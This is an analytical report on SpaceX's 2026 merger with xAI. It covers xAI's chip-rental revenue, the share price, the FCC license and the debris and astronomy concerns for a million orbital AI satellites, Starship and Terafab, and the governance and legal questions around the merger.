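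OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December. This removed an immediate threat to Cursor, but Cursor is still vulnerable because OpenAI has shown that it is willing to cut off a customer because of who owns it. Another cutoff would matter less if Grok got better at coding.

### A developer of models or a landlord?

SpaceX called Grok 4.5 its "largest and smartest model yet", which compares it only with earlier versions of Grok. In October, the Reuters story *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, published by KSL, described xAI's software as overshadowed by that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI's business as closer to a cloud provider's than to an AI lab's.

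Before the listing, the short seller Chanos had argued that xAI was becoming a business that rented out chips. The revenue figures show that he was right about where the money would come from. In the second quarter, subscriptions to Grok and X, together with data sales, brought in about $600 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid more than eight times as much for chips that xAI could have used for Grok.

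xAI still spends like a developer. Its research and development cost $2.2 billion in the second quarter, equal to 85 percent of the segment's revenue, and a pure landlord would have no use for most of that. However, the figure was 8 percent lower than in the first quarter, while the rated power of xAI's computing rose from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts. A likely reason is that some chips went from training Grok to serving tenants, which moves their cost to another line of the accounts.

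Chanos's more important claim was that renting out chips is a commodity business that deserves a low valuation. So far, demand has been stronger than his claim suggests. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. It has since enlarged the contract to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to 杨, or about $3.1 billion a month from December.

SpaceX's third-quarter operating result depended on payments from Anthropic, which can still leave on 90 days' notice, with exit rights that begin in January and March 2027. If Anthropic had paid nothing that quarter and SpaceX's costs had stayed the same, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion. SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, because it left out every period that either side could cancel. The original Anthropic and Google contracts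 alone had a headline value of $74 billion at full fees.

If Anthropic left, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or use them for Grok, but that would be hard if Anthropic had left because demand for AI had fallen. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett thinks the AI boom ultimately needs paying customers outside the technology industry. xAI's three named tenants are all AI developers, and SpaceX did not disclose how much of the segment's revenue came from other industries.

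Musk's answer concerns survival more than valuation. He predicted in October that most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would fail or merge, because lenders had almost stopped financing those without substantial revenue from other businesses. SpaceX has other businesses in Starlink and its rockets. This is an advantage, since Starlink's operating profit nearly doubled in a year and SpaceX's lenders have a claim on it. It supports the view that SpaceX will outlast other neoclouds, but doesn't show that xAI's own business is different from theirs.

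Musk has also set a target of $100 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) by the end of 2026. The third quarter's rate was $58 billion. Anthropic's larger contract would add about $17 billion and Google's full fee at most $11 billion, bringing the rate to at most about $86 billion. The rest would have to come from Starlink, Cursor or new tenants within three months. If SpaceX reached the target, close to half the revenue would be rent from Anthropic and Google.

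### The share price from June to December

SpaceX shares first closed at about $161 and rose within days to a peak of $211, according to Fortune (2026). Google's stock page shows a high of $225.64, probably an intraday price rather than a closing one. In July the shares fell below the $135 offer price, and by early August they had lost roughly half their peak value. Google's page shows a low of $104.83, which valued SpaceX at about $1.38 trillion, still slightly above Damodaran's estimate before the listing and far above Morningstar's.

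The August results were better than expected. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) calculates that revenue was 14.6 percent above the average forecast, and Fortune (2026) reported that the net loss was less than half what analysts had predicted. The shares still fell 11 percent, most likely because of capital expenditure, which had reached $18.4 billion in one quarter. That is a pace of $73.5 billion a year, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had expected.

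By 20 October the share price had recovered to about $146, based on Gerut's estimate that Musk's promise of one share for each of 72 million American children would cost $10.5 billion. On 4 December SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion, almost the same as at the offer price. Because the company had issued more shares since the offering, this was about $132 a share.

### What xAI's former owners gained

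Each xAI share became 0.7165 of today's SpaceX shares, so its value since the merger is easy to follow.

| | SpaceX share | Value per former xAI share | Change since the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger price, February | $105.32 | $75.46 | |
| First close, 12 June | About $161 | $115 | +53% |
| Peak, June | $211 | $151 | +100% |
| Lowest price since listing | $104.83 | $75 | −0.5% |
| 4 December | About $132 | $94 | +25% |

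The June gains were mostly unrealized, because Musk and other insiders had agreed not to sell for 366 days, and other early investors for 180 days, with some exceptions after quarterly results. By the time the early investors could sell, the price had fallen. At the lowest price, investors in xAI's January funding round had made no gain, and xAI workers who had chosen $75.46 a share in cash were no worse off than if they had kept their shares. By 4 December, the shares were worth about $19 more each than the cash, before tax, and Tesla's $2 billion investment was worth $2.5 billion. Investors who had bought xAI shares at $36.56 in mid-2025 had holdings worth 2.6 times what they had paid, but most of that gain came before the merger, when xAI's private valuation doubled.

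These results do not show whether the merger was a good deal for either side. From 2 February onward, the former owners of xAI and SpaceX held the same shares and so had the same percentage return. That would have been true even if the exchange ratio had been half as generous to xAI, although the share price might have been higher because SpaceX would have issued fewer shares. Judging the deal would require knowing how the two companies would have done separately, and there is no share price for that.

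Many other factors also affected the share price. In June, shares were scarce and index funds bought them automatically. Over the summer, investors worried about spending by AI companies in general. SpaceX also rented out its chips, bought Cursor and held merger talks with Tesla. The restrictions on share sales by early investors were due to end around 9 December, which gave other shareholders a reason to sell first.

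A crude comparison suggests that SpaceX's pre-merger shareholders gained from the merger. Their 9.5 billion shares were worth about $1.25 trillion on 4 December, when the whole company was trading at about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, Starlink and the rockets alone would have been worth about $860 billion. But using one multiple for the whole company probably overvalues xAI, because it treats a dollar of cancellable rent as equal to a dollar of Starlink subscriptions. If investors would have paid 45 times revenue for Starlink and the rockets alone, the pre-merger shareholders gained nothing.

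## January to December 2026: SpaceX's license, satellites and rockets for orbital computing

None of the AI segment's revenue in 2026 came from computing in orbit. By early December SpaceX had a license for up to a million AI satellites, a design for the first of them and a rocket that had reached orbit twice, but the company had not yet launched an AI satellite.

### The application

SpaceX applied to the FCC for a license for its orbital data centers on 30 January 2026, the day before it signed the merger agreement with xAI. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a network of up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. The satellites would send nearly all their data by laser to one another and to Starlink satellites, which would pass it to the ground. The FCC licenses radio, not lasers, so SpaceX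 needed the license mainly for a backup radio link for tracking and commanding satellites when the lasers fail.

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive four sets of rules. It wanted the FCC to consider its application separately from rival requests for the same frequencies. It also wanted to be exempt from deployment deadlines and from the bond that operators forfeit if they miss those deadlines. The fourth waiver would let it leave out some details of its radio beams and orbits.

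It supplied a sample layout in March, in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

| Altitude, kilometers | Tilt to the equator | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 | About 30° | 249,750 |
| 707–744 | About 98° | 244,882 |
| 946–978 | About 30° | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | About 99° | 253,858 |
| Total | | 998,240 |

Only the steeply tilted orbits can stay in almost constant sunlight. Half the satellites would be in orbits tilted 30 degrees and would pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap, so they would need batteries or their chips would sit idle there. SpaceX probably included the 30-degree orbits because the sunnier ones would otherwise be too crowded.

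Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) asked the FCC to refuse the license. Amazon called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" that would take centuries to build, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). At the current output of SpaceX's Redmond plant, building the satellites would take about 280 years. SpaceX replied that Amazon could not call the plan both unrealistic and a threat to competition. The two claims are compatible, because an operator can hold back competitors by reserving frequencies it never uses. But SpaceX had not asked for exclusive rights, so Amazon's objection about competition was weak.

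Within days of Amazon's petition, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote on X that Amazon should concentrate on its own satellites, which were about 1,000 short of the number required by an upcoming deadline. The criticism was fair, but Carr made it more than eight months before his agency ruled on the application.

### The FCC's decision

The FCC approved most of the application on 25 November and rejected all three petitions. It restricted the satellites to six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers and granted only half the downlink frequencies SpaceX requested. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use those frequencies only for backup and emergencies and must stop transmitting if it causes documented harmful interference.

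SpaceX did not get its exemption from deadlines, but the first deadline is very easy to meet. The table shows the minimum launch rate needed to meet each one. The figures are based on AI1 satellites of about 2.1 tons each and 100 tons per Starship flight.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | New satellites per year since the previous deadline | Starship flights per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | | |
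| November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | About 1,070 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | About 2,860 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | About 5,360 |

These figures leave out replacements. If satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year just to keep a million in service.

SpaceX has 12 years to deploy half of its constellation and 14 to finish it, compared with six and nine under the FCC's older rules. It also does not have to post a bond, which *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026) treats as a sign of how little the license demands. But the old bond was at most $5 million for a network of this type, too little to influence a company with $51 billion in cash. The FCC had replaced its satellite rules in July, when Carr said that companies should be able to operate "hundreds of thousands of satellites" (FCC).

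The license is weak evidence that SpaceX can build the network, because the FCC said that commercial viability was not for it to judge. Investors seem to have expected the approval, since SpaceX's shares rose only 1.3 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

### Collisions and dead satellites

Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cites a European Space Agency count of about 16,910 satellites in orbit in February 2026. Roughly 10,000 of them belonged to Starlink. The million satellites SpaceX proposed to add would be about 59 times the existing total and 100 times the number in Starlink.

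SpaceX told the FCC that its network would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each of the 1,544 rings of satellites in its layout. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is a poor measure of collision risk, because any other object at those altitudes would cross the rings many times a day for as long as it stayed in orbit.

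Each near-polar ring would hold more than 11,000 satellites in a single orbit, about 4 kilometers apart. At orbital speed, each satellite would reach the position of the one ahead in half a second. Neighbors would drift toward each other only slowly, because they would all be moving in the same direction. Objects on crossing paths are a greater danger, with relative speeds of 8 kilometers a second or more. The 30-degree and near-polar bands in SpaceX's layout overlap by 11 kilometers in altitude, so SpaceX would also have to keep its own satellites apart there.

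SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 per satellite per year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million a year, more than one every second. Many of these would be precautionary, because SpaceX moves its satellites even when the risk of collision is very small. But the rate could be higher, because there is more old debris at 700 to 1,000 kilometers than at Starlink's altitude.

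A satellite that can no longer steer is a bigger problem, because it stays in orbit until drag from the thin air brings it down. Below 600 kilometers, this usually happens within several years. At 800 kilometers it can take more than a century, and at 1,000 kilometers a thousand years. AI1's large, light panels would increase the drag and bring it down considerably sooner, but dense fragments from a collision would stay up.

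SpaceX said in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That is an excellent record, but it leaves out failed satellites that are no longer in orbit, and dead satellites in low orbits fall out on their own. SpaceX was also moving Starlink satellites from about 550 kilometers down to 480 for safety, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*. A Starlink satellite had released a small amount of debris at 418 kilometers in December 2025. If 1 percent of the AI satellites failed before SpaceX could remove them, 10,000 dead satellites would be in orbit, as many as Starlink has working.

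The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometers. SpaceX must submit a final plan and get its license modified before it uses the other four bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). This is the most important condition in the license because all the satellites in SpaceX's March layout were above 600 kilometers.

The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wants permission to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead. The FCC put off deciding whether to allow this. It requires reports twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators had to act on a close approach.

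### The night sky and the upper atmosphere

With SpaceX's March layout, an average of about 58,000 satellites would be above the horizon at any point on Earth. By comparison, about 4,500 stars are visible to the naked eye at one time under a very dark sky. Many of the satellites would be in Earth's shadow at night, but those in the sunniest orbits would pass overhead around dusk and dawn.

SpaceX's goal is to keep the satellites at magnitude 7, the limit that astronomers' organizations recommend. Larger magnitudes are fainter, and a satellite at magnitude 7 would be invisible to the naked eye, about 2.5 times fainter than the dimmest stars most people can see. It would still leave trails in images from large telescopes, which detect objects millions of times fainter. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) is also concerned that heat from the satellites could interfere with infrared telescopes.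 Darker surfaces would not solve this problem, because the satellites have to give off their heat as infrared light.

AI1 satellites will be hard to keep faint. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their width as 70 to 75 meters, wider than the wingspan of a Boeing 747. A satellite in a higher orbit looks dimmer but stays in sunlight longer after dusk. SpaceX had not put an AI1 satellite in orbit, so astronomers could not measure its brightness.

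Satellites also leave metal in the upper atmosphere when they re-enter and burn up. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the larger stratospheric particles they sampled contained metals from spacecraft. Researchers at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide, which can contribute to ozone loss. They expected the constellations planned at the time to release about 360 tons a year.

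Replacing a million AI1 satellites every five years would send far more metal into the atmosphere:

200,000 satellites a year × 2.1 tons = 420,000 tons a year

If aluminum oxide made up the same share as in the 2024 estimate, this would produce about 50,000 tons of it a year, 140 times the earlier projection. The true figure could be much lower because AI1 contains different materials, but scientists have not been able to observe anything on this scale. Sending old satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid the pollution, but it would take much more propellant, and a satellite that failed early could not reach that orbit.

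SpaceX promised to study these effects with federal agencies and to deploy in phases so it could make adjustments. It also argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions, does not cover activities in space, and that other agencies already review launches. But launch-site reviews do not cover the combined effects of hundreds of thousands of satellites burning up.

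The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The AAS was "disheartened and dismayed", and pointed out that no other licensing agency could consider its concerns. The FCC may be right about the law, but SpaceX now has a license for a million satellites, and no agency has assessed their combined effect on the atmosphere.

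### AI1 and Starmind

Musk showed a concept for a 100-kilowatt AI satellite in March. By June the design had become the more powerful AI1. That month SpaceX named the whole network Starmind, as Wall (2026) reported in *Another 'Star' is born*. SpaceX plans to build different versions of the satellite for different orbits.

AI1 is still only a design. SpaceX has long experience with mass production, lasers and steering from its Starlink satellites, but none of those satellites has had to cool a full rack of AI chips.

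### Starship's four flights

SpaceX flew Starship four times in 2026, from its 12th test flight to its 15th. It planned to release the first of its larger V3 Starlink satellites on a suborbital path during the 13th flight, in July, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026).

Starship's 14th flight, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit. It deployed 26 V3 satellites, but an engine failed and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Starship Reaches Orbit for the First Time* (2026). If each satellite weighs about two tons, the cargo weighed roughly 50 tons, half of what the current Starship is supposed to carry. The same weight of AI1 satellites would provide about 3.5 megawatts.

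On Starship's 15th flight, in mid-November, the launch tower caught the upper stage when it returned from orbit, according to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026). The source is a hobby blog, but a news photograph in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) also shows Starship coming back from that flight. SpaceX had reused Starship's booster in 2025, but the upper stage is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit much faster and must survive the heat. Recovering one intact was probably the year's most important technical result for orbital computing, since cheap launch depends on flying both stages many times. SpaceX has not yet shown how quickly or cheaply it can prepare a recovered upper stage for another flight.

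Launch approvals are another limit. According to Canales, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. If each carried 100 tons of AI1 satellites, the launches would add about 1 gigawatt of capacity a year, less than xAI already has on the ground.

Canales, who used to work for Viasat, concludes that SpaceX will build a pilot fleet at most. That seems too pessimistic if Starship works. With 145 flights a year and satellites that last five years, SpaceX could sustain a fleet of about 34,000 satellites, more than three times the size of Starlink but only 3 percent of what the license allows.

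### Terafab

SpaceX would also need an enormous number of chips. On 21 March 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, and Intel joined the project in April. The long-term goal is for the plant to make enough chips each year to use 1,000 gigawatts of power. Musk put the world's current output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year.

Most of Terafab's chips would go into satellites, and the rest would be used on Earth, including in Tesla's cars and robots. Musk said the chips for space would resist radiation and run hotter than ordinary ones, so that satellites could have smaller radiators. However, chips usually need more power to do the same work when they run hotter.

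The plan has become more concrete since March, but only on a much smaller scale. Tesla broke ground in April on a research plant in Austin, which Musk said would cost about $3 billion. In August the companies chose a site in Grimes County for the main plant and estimated that the first phase would cost $16.8 billion. That is about the cost of one advanced chip factory, so the first phase could supply only a small part of a terawatt. All phases together could cost up to $119 billion, according to county filings.

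An agreement with the state schedules construction from December 2026 to the end of 2028. New chip plants usually need many months after construction to reach full production, so Terafab is unlikely to help Musk meet the memo's forecast of cheap orbital computing by early 2029. SpaceX's prospectus described the project as in its "very early stages". Neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in it, and the companies had not settled the financial terms.

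If Terafab met its goal, launch capacity would soon become a tighter limit than chips. Launching a terawatt of AI1 satellites every year would take about 143,000 Starship flights, or 390 a day.

### What SpaceX told investors

In its prospectus, SpaceX gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment and warned that orbital data centers might never be commercially viable. It also said that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year". Four independent cost models reviewed by Canales support the warning about viability. In them, computing in orbit costs from roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as computing on the ground.

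Musk has since given earlier dates. *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Васин, 2026) reports that in August he promised launches from early 2027 and 10 gigawatts in orbit by the end of that year. That would take about ten times as many Starship flights as US authorities now allow in a year. The 10-gigawatt figure may be a mix-up, because it matches Musk's later target for data centers on land. His latest date for the first launch is the third quarter of 2027.

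A first launch in 2027 is plausible, because SpaceX has a working satellite business and needs only one Starship flight, or perhaps a Falcon 9, to test the design. A test launch would not contradict the prospectus, which was about deploying a network. Large numbers of satellites by 2029 are much less likely, since SpaceX would need many more launch approvals, an accepted debris plan for the higher orbits, and AI satellites from a factory that does not yet make them.

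| Date in 2026 | Promise or plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Up to a million satellites, as high as 2,000 km | Licensed up to 1,002 km, with an accepted debris plan only below 600 km |
| 2 February | Orbit to be the cheapest place for AI computing in two to three years | No AI satellite launched; the forecast runs out in February 2029 |
| 2 February | Hourly Starship flights carrying 200 tons each | Four test flights in 2026, two of them to orbit |
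| 16 March | Satellites no brighter than magnitude 7 | No satellite in orbit to measure |
| 21 March | Terafab to make a terawatt of chips a year | Research plant under construction; first phase of the main plant scheduled for completion in late 2028 |
| May | First deployment "as early as 2028" | Not yet due |
| August | 10 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2027, according to Васин | None in orbit |
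| November | First AI1 launch in the third quarter of 2027 and massive scale by 2029 | Not yet due |

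## Who judged the deal fair, from the xAI merger to the failed Tesla talks

SpaceX's directors unanimously approved the purchase of xAI, and xAI's only director, Musk, approved the sale. In the autumn of 2026 SpaceX also tried to merge with Tesla, but this time Musk had to leave the negotiating to other directors. On 7 December the two companies announced that they had failed to agree on terms, including the price.

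### The usual protections

A buyer normally wants a low price and a seller a high one, so a price that both accept is some evidence of what a company is worth. When one person controls both sides, the price is much weaker evidence for outsiders. He may favor the company in which he has the larger stake, or care more about completing the deal than about its terms, and the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

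Companies commonly handle such conflicts of interest in three ways. The board can form a special committee of directors who have no interest in the other company. The committee hires its own advisers and can reject the deal. An investment bank can write a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair from a financial point of view. The company can also make the deal depend on a vote of only the shareholders who have no conflict. A fairness opinion is probably the weakest of these, because the company pays the bank and a wide range of prices can pass as fair.

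The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) cites the columnist Matt Levine, who thought a merger of two Musk companies would ordinarily involve all three protections if it affected public shareholders. He added that "someone would probably own the shares, dislike the merger, and sue." In February 2026 neither SpaceX nor xAI had public shareholders.

### Who approved the xAI merger

SpaceX's merger agreement does not name xAI's "sole director", but according to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk was on xAI's board until the merger, so the sole director must have been Musk. He determined that the deal was fair to xAI's shareholders, recommended that they approve it and signed for xAI as its president. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, signed for SpaceX. Musk and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had set Johnsen's salary.

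Six of the eight directors listed in the prospectus were already on SpaceX's board when it approved the merger. The other two, Ira Ehrenpreis and Randy Glein, joined in February.

| Director | On the board since | Connection to Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2002 | Controlled both companies |
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Co-founded PayPal with Musk |
| Gwynne Shotwell | 2009 | SpaceX's president, whose salary Musk set |
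| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Tesla director until 2020 |
| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | His firm, Valor, leased chips to xAI; Tesla director until 2021 |
| Donald Harrison | 2015 | Executive at Google, a SpaceX shareholder and a competitor of xAI |

SpaceX later classified Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek as independent under Nasdaq's rules, so it had enough candidates for a committee. Nasdaq's test is mainly about a director's ties to the company, but a judge reviewing a deal with Musk would also want to know about ties to Musk.

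There is no sign that SpaceX formed a committee. The merger agreement mentions neither a committee nor an abstention by Musk. It describes the directors' decision as unanimous, so he probably voted for the purchase as well as the sale. The prospectus's section on related-party transactions covers the merger in a few lines and does not explain how the board handled Musk's conflict of interest. TaxProf Blog wrote in March that the companies had not obtained fairness opinions from an investment bank or consulted all their investors.

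The merger also didn't need the approval of unconflicted shareholders. Musk had enough votes to approve it at both companies. He probably also controlled the separate vote of xAI's preferred shareholders, which might otherwise have protected outside investors. Of xAI's 2.04 billion preferred shares, 750 million were high-vote shares, and Musk seems to have owned most of those. If they carried ten votes each, as SpaceX's high-vote shares do, the 750 million shares had 85 percent of the preferred votes.

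The companies at least had separate lawyers, with Gibson Dunn representing SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell representing xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026). That was an improvement on xAI's purchase of X in 2025, when Sullivan & Cromwell worked for both companies and for Musk. But Sullivan & Cromwell had handled several of Musk's deals since 2024, and it is not a lawyer's job to decide what a company is worth.

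The lawyers seem to have expected objections. The agreement let either company refuse to close if the other suffered serious damage, but a shareholder lawsuit alleging that directors had breached their duties did not count as damage.

SpaceX adopted stricter procedures only when it listed in June, four months after the xAI merger. It created an audit committee, initially made up of Glein and Jurvetson, to approve or reject deals with directors, executives and large shareholders. Members may not take part in decisions about their own deals. The Race to the Bottom's *SpaceX & xAI*, a commentary on the merger, had predicted that the directors would adopt a stricter conflict-of-interest policy to avoid the trouble that followed Musk's earlier deals.

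### Who gained if the price was wrong?

xAI's owners received about 20 percent of the combined company. Suppose that SpaceX really was worth $1 trillion but that xAI was worth only half its stated price, or $125 billion. The combined company would then be worth $1.125 trillion, and the 20 percent stake $225 billion. xAI's owners would have gained $100 billion at the expense of SpaceX's earlier shareholders. If xAI was worth $375 billion instead, the same sum would have gone the other way.

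| | If xAI was worth $125 billion | If xAI was worth $375 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's earlier shareholders | Lost $100 billion | Gained $100 billion |
| xAI's owners | Gained $100 billion | Lost $100 billion |
| Of which X's former owners, including Musk | About $25 billion | About $25 billion |
| Musk, counting both stakes | Gained at most about $29 billion | Lost at most about $29 billion |
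| A SpaceX employee with 1,000 of today's shares | Lost about $10,500 | Gained about $10,500 |
| Tesla, on its $2 billion investment | Gained $0.8 billion | Lost $0.8 billion |

A wrong price would have affected Musk only if he owned different percentages of the two companies, and the effect would have grown with the difference. The prospectus implies that he owned about 42 percent of the combined company, excluding options and shares he had not yet earned. The $29 billion in the table is based on the assumptions that he had owned all of xAI's high-vote shares and that all his low-vote SpaceX shares came from his xAI stake. In that case, he would have owned about 66 percent of xAI and 37 percent of SpaceX before the merger. The real gap was probably much smaller, because xAI's staff also held high-vote shares.

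Musk therefore had less to gain from an inflated price than his control of both companies might suggest. But he had other reasons to want the merger at any price, such as giving xAI access to SpaceX's credit and his Twitter backers a way to exit their investment. His January share award seems a weak motive. SpaceX had granted him a billion shares (adjusted for the later split) that depend partly on the company reaching certain market values, but it adjusted those targets for the merger, so adding xAI's $250 billion presumably did not bring him closer to them.

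X's former owners had received 29 percent of xAI in March 2025, and later share sales reduced their stake to about a quarter. Those who owned no SpaceX shares had the most to gain from an inflated price. If xAI was worth half its stated price, they received $90 of value for every $50 they contributed. Investors who also had a large stake in SpaceX would have lost some or all of that gain on their SpaceX shares.

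Many SpaceX employees had no xAI shares to offset a loss on their SpaceX stock, and the company's employee stock plans granted Class C shares, which have no votes. xAI employees who doubted the terms could take $75.46 a share in cash, but the agreement gave SpaceX employees no such option.

Tesla had agreed to buy xAI shares at the January price. If they were worth only half that, Tesla would have overpaid, but the merger would have made up most of the loss by raising the value of its stake from $1 billion to $1.8 billion.

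### Delaware law and the SolarCity case

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts traditionally applied a strict test called "entire fairness" when a controlling shareholder was on both sides of a deal. The defendants had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. To avoid this test, a company needed approval from both an independent committee and the unconflicted shareholders.

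Delaware relaxed this rule in 2025 through a law called SB 21. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, either a committee or a vote is now enough. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026). The xAI merger appears to have had neither protection, so even under the relaxed rule, a Delaware judge would probably have had to examine whether it was fair.

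The closest precedent is Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) describes it as an earlier merger Musk arranged that salvaged a money-losing business in the name of a distant vision. Musk was chairman of both companies and owned about 22 percent of each. Tesla's shareholders sued, alleging that he had pushed the board into bailing out his investment. The other directors settled for $60 million, but Musk went to trial.

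In April 2022 a Delaware judge ruled for Musk, finding under the entire fairness test that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. The judge still criticized the process, because Musk had been too involved and the board had not formed a committee.

The ruling helps Musk somewhat, because it shows that a fair price can make up for a flawed process. But Tesla had much better evidence of a fair price than SpaceX has for xAI. SolarCity's shares traded on an exchange. Tesla hired an investment bank, lowered its offer after examining SolarCity's finances, and made the deal conditional on a vote of shareholders without conflicts, most of whom approved it. SpaceX can point only to the January funding round to support xAI's price.

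Gracias and Jurvetson were on Tesla's board when it bought SolarCity, and Gracias was also on SolarCity's board. Both therefore knew the risks of such a deal when they approved SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

### The rules in Texas and Nevada

Delaware law did not govern the xAI merger because SpaceX was incorporated in Texas and xAI in Nevada. SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla.

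Texas changed its company law in 2025 to protect directors more strongly. Courts must presume that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest. To win, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Overpaying for another company is not enough by itself, even if a director was on both sides of the deal.

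These protections apply to listed companies and to others that opt in. SpaceX was not listed when its board approved the merger, so they may not cover that decision unless the company had already opted in. If they don't, the older Texas rules would apply. Under those rules, a conflicted deal can stand if it was fair to the company, so whether the price was fair could then matter.

Nevada also requires proof of intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law before a director has to pay damages. xAI's shareholders had the right to demand "fair value" in cash if they thought $75.46 was too low, and if the company disputed the amount, a court would decide it. The agreement gave SpaceX's shareholders no equivalent right if they thought the price was too high.

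### Who can sue SpaceX's directors?

If SpaceX overpaid for xAI, the direct loss was SpaceX's, so the claim would normally belong to the company. A shareholder would have to pursue it through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Texas generally allows these suits only by people who owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so investors who first bought in June 2026 cannot challenge the merger this way.

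SpaceX's bylaws add a much higher hurdle by requiring any shareholder or group bringing a derivative suit to hold 3 percent of all the company's shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. The Texas Lawbook describes such suits as functionally unavailable to almost everyone except Musk and the largest institutions. Only Musk and the funds run by Gracias's firm reach the threshold on their own in the prospectus's table of stakes, which covers directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of shares. Neither is likely to sue over the price, because Musk sold xAI to SpaceX and Gracias's firm did business with xAI.

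Other shareholders could pool their stakes. A court might also reject the rule, although according to the prospectus, a federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

Investors who bought in June might instead have a claim that the prospectus misled them. The D&O Diary expected the risk of lawsuits to rise once SpaceX had public shareholders. However, the bylaws send nearly all shareholder claims to the Texas Business Court, a specialized state court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them. Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions. SpaceX acknowledges that some of these rules are untested, especially for claims under federal securities law, which normally only federal courts can hear.

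In March 2026 a federal jury in California found that Musk had broken securities law with two statements he made in 2022 about his planned purchase of Twitter. The plaintiffs were a class of investors who had sold Twitter shares that year, and Musk has challenged the verdict. SpaceX's rules are meant to keep similar claims against the company and its directors out of federal court and away from juries, and to make shareholders bring them individually. An employee who lost $10,500 on the xAI merger could hardly afford to bring such a claim alone.

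### Musk's control of SpaceX

After the listing, Musk owned less than half of the company but had 82.4 percent of the votes. His votes include those of 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned. Earning them depends on higher market values and on either a colony of a million people on Mars or data centers beyond Earth. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by The Texas Lawbook, said he had found a way to "hack the normal rules of corporate organization". The unearned shares carry about a fifth of all the votes, but Musk would still have about 78 percent without them.

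Musk also controls the board, because holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect five of its eight directors and he owned 91.6 percent of those shares after the listing. Only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, so for now nobody can remove him without his consent.

Because Musk has more than half the votes, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent committee for pay and nominations. At the listing, five of its eight directors counted as independent: Ehrenpreis, Glein, Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek. SpaceX can give up that majority at any time, and it put Gracias, who does not count as independent, on the pay and nominating committee.

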